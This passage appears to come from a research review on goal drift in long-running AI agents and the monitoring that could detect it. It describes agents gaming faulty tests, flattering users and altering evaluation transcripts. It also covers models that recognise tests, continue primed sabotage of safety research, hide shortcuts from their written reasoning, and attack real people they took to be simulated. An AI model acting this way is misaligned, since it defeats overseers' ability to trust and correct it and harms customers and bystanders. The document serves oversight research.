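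After a summary, violations rose most for company rules, because a model follows these only when told to. They rose by 50 percentage points for rules such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Keeping the rule in a system message that the software never summarised prevented the increase, and so did adding it back after every summary.

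This is drift only in a loose sense, since the agent no longer has the instruction it violates. The cause is still a feedback loop, because a model writes the summary, which becomes the agent's next input. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30 percent figure probably overstates the problem for software that keeps more of the text.

### Memories that change behaviour

Some agents also store information for later tasks. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether irrelevant facts about a user affect professional work. In one example, an agent has stored the fact that its user skims novels, and it chooses a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, memories like this changed 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings for the worse, compared with 5 to 12 percent for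 neutral memories.

These figures are a worst case, because the researchers had a model rewrite each of the 105 scenarios repeatedly to produce as much drift as possible. They then gave the agents memories written for other scenarios, which removed shared words such as "quick". The effect fell by 15 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59 percent for GPT-5.4. Common memory software could also worsen the problem by storing a personal habit as a general instruction.

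Memory can reproduce the effects of retraining without changing the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save highly rated interactions and retrieve similar ones to guide new decisions. Suppose a customer-service agent gives refunds in 20 of 100 conversations. Customers give top ratings to 90 percent of conversations with a refund and 50 percent of those without. The agent saves the 58 top-rated conversations, of which 18, or 31 percent, include a refund. If it then gives refunds at the rate found in its memory, and starts a new memory each round, the refund rate rises to 31, 45 and then 59 percent. The share of top ratings rises from 58 to 74 percent over the same rounds, so an operator who monitors only customer satisfaction would see steady improvement while the company pays for more and more refunds.

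*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that accumulated memories could make an agent behave less safely and pursue good ratings at the expense of its task. In one customer-service simulation, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly deteriorated, so a shorter test would have missed the change.

### Longer simulations

Average results can also hide such failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failing behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly related to how full the context was. They aren't necessarily goal drift, because an agent can fail at a goal without switching to another.

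*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had lasting memories, internet access and more than 120 tools, and they could vote on their own rules. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. All five started with the same roles and rules, but their outcomes ranged from stable government to the loss of the whole population, and the differences were visible within the first week. Agents based on the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in a single-model town.

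Each condition had only one town, so some of these differences could be due to chance. A second town with the same model might have ended differently because of a small early event. The agents were also free to make many of their own plans, so their behaviour is hard to score against an instructed goal.

### Feedback without retraining

In-context reward hacking occurs when a model revises its output in response to feedback and improves the measured result at the expense of what the user wanted. The model's parameters do not change. Suppose an agent writes a charity's emails and sees how many people open each one. If alarming subject lines get more opens, it may make each email more alarming than the last, even though it was told to inform donors accurately. *COBALT* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues as early work on this kind of feedback.

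*COBALT* examined a simpler version by giving models programming tasks in which some of the tests were wrong. A model might write a correct function, fail a test, and then change the function to give the wrong answer the test required. Even the latest models in the study did this many times. This shows that bad feedback can corrupt an agent's work, but the models could not edit the tests, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would alter the feedback itself.

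### Making one's own inputs easier

The idea that an algorithm might learn to alter its inputs predates language-model agents. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distribution shift for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own outputs. Krueger and colleagues asked when training would lead an algorithm to steer its inputs instead of only learning from them. A recommender, for example, might steer its users' tastes.

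They designed a small game to find out. In each round, the algorithm either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. An algorithm that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the algorithm to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. If it learns to cooperate, training has led it to accept less reward now to make the next round easier.

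Algorithms trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. The researchers then kept the reward the same but used population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Copies that happened to cooperate earned more over time, so they were more likely to survive, and in large populations cooperation often became common. One other standard algorithm kept cooperating in three of five runs without this selection.

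As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each copy to a different environment after every round, so that another copy benefited from its cooperation. This nearly eliminated the problem in the game, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The experiments used tiny models in invented environments, so they show that selection can have this effect, but not how often it does in modern agents.

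### Evidence from real use

Reports from real deployments are less controlled. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of 695 cases of failure between people and agents, or 8 percent, as behaviour that drifted over repeated interactions. The sample leaves out deployments that went well, so this is not the rate of drift for agents in general.

An agent based on Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to lower prices and give away stock. It eventually set prices to zero and bought a live fish, and the business went broke. The customers were real, but there was no second agent for comparison, so it is unclear whether the agent's earlier concessions made later ones more likely or whether it would have given in to the same requests on the first day.

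The best-documented case of a model changing through training on users' approval is a ChatGPT update from April 2025. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

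OpenAI's test results before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the trial's measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn approval would tend to do well. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, but it released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement by OpenAI that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

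This was a chatbot rather than an agent working on a long task, and OpenAI could not attribute the change to the ratings alone. The change also came from a single update rather than a loop over many rounds of training, and it was large enough for OpenAI to recognise within days. Smaller updates, each slightly more agreeable than the last, might have raised users' ratings every time without any one causing alarm.

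## What monitoring could detect goal drift in an agent that shapes its own environment?

An agent can alter the records, people and measures that its operator uses to judge it. If its score stays steady, the agent may have kept to its goal, or it may have changed what the score measures. Simulations can avoid this problem. Arike and colleagues chose stock trading partly because they could score agents on their trades rather than on what the agents said about their goals. An agent that works for a company, however, may be able to edit the records the company uses to score it.

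The most direct check is to give the same tasks to two copies of the agent, one with its accumulated notes and one without. Researchers have tried similar comparisons on agents and found drift that did not appear when the agents started fresh. Work on predictive models supports using protected outcome records, random holdouts and sequential tests, but their value for agents is inferred from that work.

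### An agent that reduces complaints

A hypothetical online shop sends out 10,000 parcels a month, of which 500 arrive late or get lost. Sixty percent of the affected customers complain, and 80 percent of those who complain get a refund or replacement. The other affected customers get nothing. The shop puts an agent in charge of customer messages, the complaint form and the choice of courier, and tells it to reduce complaints by solving the problems behind them. Six months later, complaints have halved, which could have happened in two ways.

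| Each month | Before the agent | If it solves problems | If it makes complaining harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or lost parcels | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Affected customers who complain | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Complaints | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Affected customers who get nothing | 260 | 130 | 380 |

The agent can produce the outcome in the last column without planning it. It might add a question to the form to speed up refunds, see complaints drop, note that the change worked and add another question. Some customers who give up will then shop elsewhere, which lowers complaints further. Krueger and colleagues describe a similar effect in news recommendation, where inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away and the system seems to perform better with the readers who remain.

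An agent can change its environment without drifting from its goal. The shop wants its agent to find a better courier, for example, and Krueger and colleagues give the similar example of a collision alarm that prevents the crashes it predicts. The tests for predictive models check whether a model affects its own data. The shop already knows that its agent does, and needs to find out whether the effect serves the goal.

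No check will work well if the goal is vague. If the shop had told the agent only to reduce complaints, making the form longer would arguably have followed the instructions. In the stock-trading simulation, Menon and colleagues compared two prompts, only one of which stated that the budget included stocks the agent already held. After taking over a drifted run, GPT-5 mini consistently returned to its goal only when given the explicit prompt. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all with that prompt.

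### Fixed test tasks

Each month, the shop could make a copy of the agent, give it the same 100 invented messages from customers who want to complain, and count how many it registers as complaints. A fall from 95 to 70 would signal drift. Testing a copy and then deleting it keeps the test out of the working agent's notes.

If the copy starts with a clean context, the test mainly detects changes in the underlying model, such as the update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. It misses changes in the agent's notes and surroundings. An agent could register all 100 test complaints even though its long complaint form kept half of the real ones from being submitted.

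Evaluators already run fixed tests on agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests that this government body runs on models before their release. Evaluators can use such tests to compare a new model with an old one, but not to follow one agent through months of work. Some models also cheat on tests of their abilities, and the institute treats the number of cases it detects as a lower bound because its monitor may miss some.

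A test can also include an opportunity to make later tasks easier. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, an algorithm predicts two numbers, and the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Algorithms trained in the ordinary way ignored this opportunity and so passed, but population-based training could make them fail often. The shop could simulate a month in which a longer form would leave the agent with fewer messages to answer. This would show whether the agent tends to change the measure, but not whether the tendency is new.

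### The same task with and without the agent's notes

For this check, the shop gives two copies of the current model the same instructions and the same 100 messages. One copy also gets the working agent's accumulated notes, memories and summaries. If the copy without this material registers 95 complaints and the one with it registers 70, the material explains the difference, apart from random variation. A change in the shop's real customers cannot explain it, because both copies receive the same messages.

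The closest trial of this check is Menon and colleagues' handoff experiment, in which several newer models adopted a weaker agent's drift. When the weaker agent had pursued a temporary goal for 16 quarters, two of the models that replaced it consistently returned to the right goal within ten quarters. When it had done so for 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did. Because fewer models recovered from the longer history, the shop would need to repeat the check as the notes grow. It would also need to run each copy several times, since the same model often behaved differently from run to run.

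UK AISI found a smaller effect in a more serious setting. None of the models it tested sabotaged safety research unprompted. When the history already contained the start of such sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Tests from a clean start would have missed this difference. However, neither experiment used notes that an agent had built up over months of real work.

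A difference between the copies is not always drift. A manager may have told the agent to send complaints about a recalled product to another team, and the clean copy would not have that instruction. Staff therefore have to find and read the notes responsible. They can remove half the notes, repeat the test and continue with whichever half causes the difference. If a single note among 64 is responsible, they will find it in six rounds.

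The check misses anything that affects both copies equally, including a change in the model itself.

### A fresh copy from the launch date

The shop could save the original model and instructions when it launches the agent. Later, it could run a fresh copy from them, show it the current complaint form and ask for improvements. If the fresh copy suggests removing four questions while the working agent suggests adding one, the agent has probably drifted. Unlike the comparison of notes, this check can also detect a change in the underlying model since launch.

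Arike and colleagues used this approach with agents in a stock-trading simulation, where the baseline runs served as fresh copies. They could restart the market for each run, but a shop can't bring back the customers it had in January. A fresh copy given 150 complaints a month and a 12-question form may treat both as normal, so it would help to show it the original form and the courier's records.

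The comparison also misses faults that the original model had. If that model tended to recommend long forms, both copies will recommend them. The shop may also lose access to the original model if its developer retires it.

### Outcome records the agent cannot edit

The courier keeps its own list of late and lost parcels, and the payment company and the warehouse record refunds and replacements. The agent can affect what goes into these records but cannot rewrite them. If complaints and late parcels both fall by half, the agent is doing its job. But the complaint count has become misleading if late parcels stay at 500 while the number of affected customers who get neither a refund nor a replacement rises from 260 to 380.

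The idea comes from work on predictors, where counts of doctor visits could have exposed the errors in Google's flu estimates. There is also evidence that agents' own records need protection. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which the nonprofit evaluator METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

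Outside records miss problems that no outsider writes down, such as rude replies. They also don't identify the cause, since a postal strike could increase unsolved problems just as a worse complaint form could. A shop that surveys only its current customers will also not hear from those who gave up. Similarly, Feng and colleagues warn that patients may join or leave a hospital because of how its model performs, which changes the group the hospital can monitor.

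### A random share of cases without the agent

In a holdout, staff would handle a random 1,000 of the 10,000 parcels each month, using the original form and courier. Based on the figures in the table, 26 of those customers (2.6 percent) would have an unsolved problem. Among the agent's 9,000 customers, the rate would be 3.8 percent (342 customers) if the agent had made complaining harder, and 1.3 percent if it had found a better courier.

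A holdout has to measure outcomes with the records that the agent cannot edit. Staff would receive complaints about 3 percent of parcels and the drifting agent about 1.5 percent, so a holdout judged by complaints would make the agent look twice as good as the staff.

A holdout measures the effect of using the agent, which is not quite the same as drift. An agent with a bad policy from its first day would produce a steady gap between its results and the staff's. A gap that grows while the staff's results stay level is better evidence of drift. The comparison misses effects that reach both groups, such as when the agent rewrites help pages that all customers read. Like the argument for outcome records, the argument for holdouts comes from work on predictors, especially medical models.

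A holdout is much more disruptive when the agent's work can't be divided into separate cases. If its only task is to negotiate the shop's courier contract, the shop could instead choose months at random in which staff take over. With four months, two of them under staff, there are six ways to choose the staff's months. Even if the agent's two months were the worst two, chance alone would produce that result one time in six. With six months, three under staff, there are 20 ways, so the chance falls to one in 20, the customary 5 percent threshold. The shop would therefore have to do without the agent for three of the six months for even the clearest result to meet that standard.

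The agent's decisions would also carry over into the staff's months, because a contract it signed in April still applies in May. Undoing its work every time could cost more than the agent saves.

### Sequential tests on the agent's choices

A sequential test, such as the cumulative sum used to monitor hospital models, could keep a running total of how far the agent's choices depart from its rate at launch. The shop might track how often the agent sends a customer with a genuine complaint to a help page instead of registering the complaint. Staff would identify the genuine complaints in a random sample of messages, without seeing what the agent had done. If the agent diverted 5 percent of genuine complaints at launch and now diverts 10 percent, the total would grow by about five for every 100 complaints.

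A sequential test works better than an ordinary test repeated every week because it limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. If each weekly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93 percent, even if nothing changes.

Feng and colleagues, who studied such alarms for a hospital readmission model, point out that choosing a measure involves a tradeoff. An overall average is easy to interpret but slow to reveal a problem in one group. Suppose a tenth of the shop's complaints involve large refunds, and the agent starts to divert half of those instead of 5 percent. The overall diversion rate rises only from 5 to 9.5 percent. Separate limits for each group would reveal the change sooner, but the shop would need more data to set them and would have to allow for extra false alarms.

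The test covers only frequent choices that the shop thought to list. Redesigning the complaint form is a single decision, so it would barely change a running total even if it deterred more people than all the diverted messages. The evidence here also comes from predictors.

### Models that recognise a test

Fixed tasks and comparisons between copies rely on staged situations, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that a situation is staged. In 96 percent of UK AISI's pre-release test runs of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

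A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic, which develops Claude, examined the model's internal activity during behavioural audits to try to measure whether it acted on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

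A constant distortion in the test results would do little harm to a check for drift. If the agent diverts half as many complaints in tests as in real work, a rise from 10 to 20 percent in real work would still show up in the tests as a rise from 5 to 10 percent. The comparison fails if the agent's ability to recognise tests changes. If the shop upgrades to a model that recognises more tests, the test result could stay at 5 percent while the real figure doubles.

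Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, and UK AISI built a tool that simulates real working environments to do this. Souly, Kirk and colleagues also tested whether models could distinguish evaluation from deployment (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). Records of real outcomes, holdouts and sequential tests avoid much of the problem of models recognizing tests because they use real customers.

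A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A bad result in the shop's tests would therefore deserve attention, but a good result would be weak evidence if the model recognised the test.

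### When written reasoning stops reporting a behaviour

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers commonly have another model review the reasoning and the actions. If the shop's agent wrote that a longer form would discourage complaints, the reviewing model could flag the change before it took effect. But if it flagged fewer changes over time, the agent could have stopped lengthening the form or just stopped writing down that reason.

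*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

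If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, it would have mentioned 888 of them. If the total rose by 26 percent to 1,260, it would have mentioned about 801. A monitor that counted only mentioned shortcuts would show a 10 percent drop even though the model was taking more of them. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention fewer of its shortcuts. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the figures may not apply to other models.

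The shop can reduce this risk by comparing the agent's reasoning with a record of what it did, such as the number of questions on the form each month. It should also avoid rewarding the agent for reasoning that looks harmless. Even without such rewards, written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

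### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic's interpretability team studies these activations, and long aimed mainly to fully explain how models work. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

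Lindsey says one motive for the change is the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Anthropic now runs monitors on deployed models using tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For the shop's agent, such a tool might show whether the idea of customers giving up was active when the agent edited the form, and whether this became more common over the months. It could miss drift that doesn't involve that idea. For example, the agent may add a question each month simply to continue a pattern set by five earlier examples in its notes.

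### What outside evaluators can see

An operator that designs, runs and reports its own checks may miss their flaws, so some AI developers now let outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace.

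Earlier reviewers saw much less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak arguments in it but cannot discover evidence that it leaves out.

The public may not see the evidence even when evaluators have greater access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust its judgement on those points.

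Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, argues that outsiders also need access to models' internal activity, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that evaluators inside a company test its monitors as well as its models. These evaluators would check whether the monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and can be trusted. Trust is a concern because developers often build monitors from their own models. If the shop used one model as both agent and monitor, the monitor might judge a 12-question complaint form reasonable, as the agent did.
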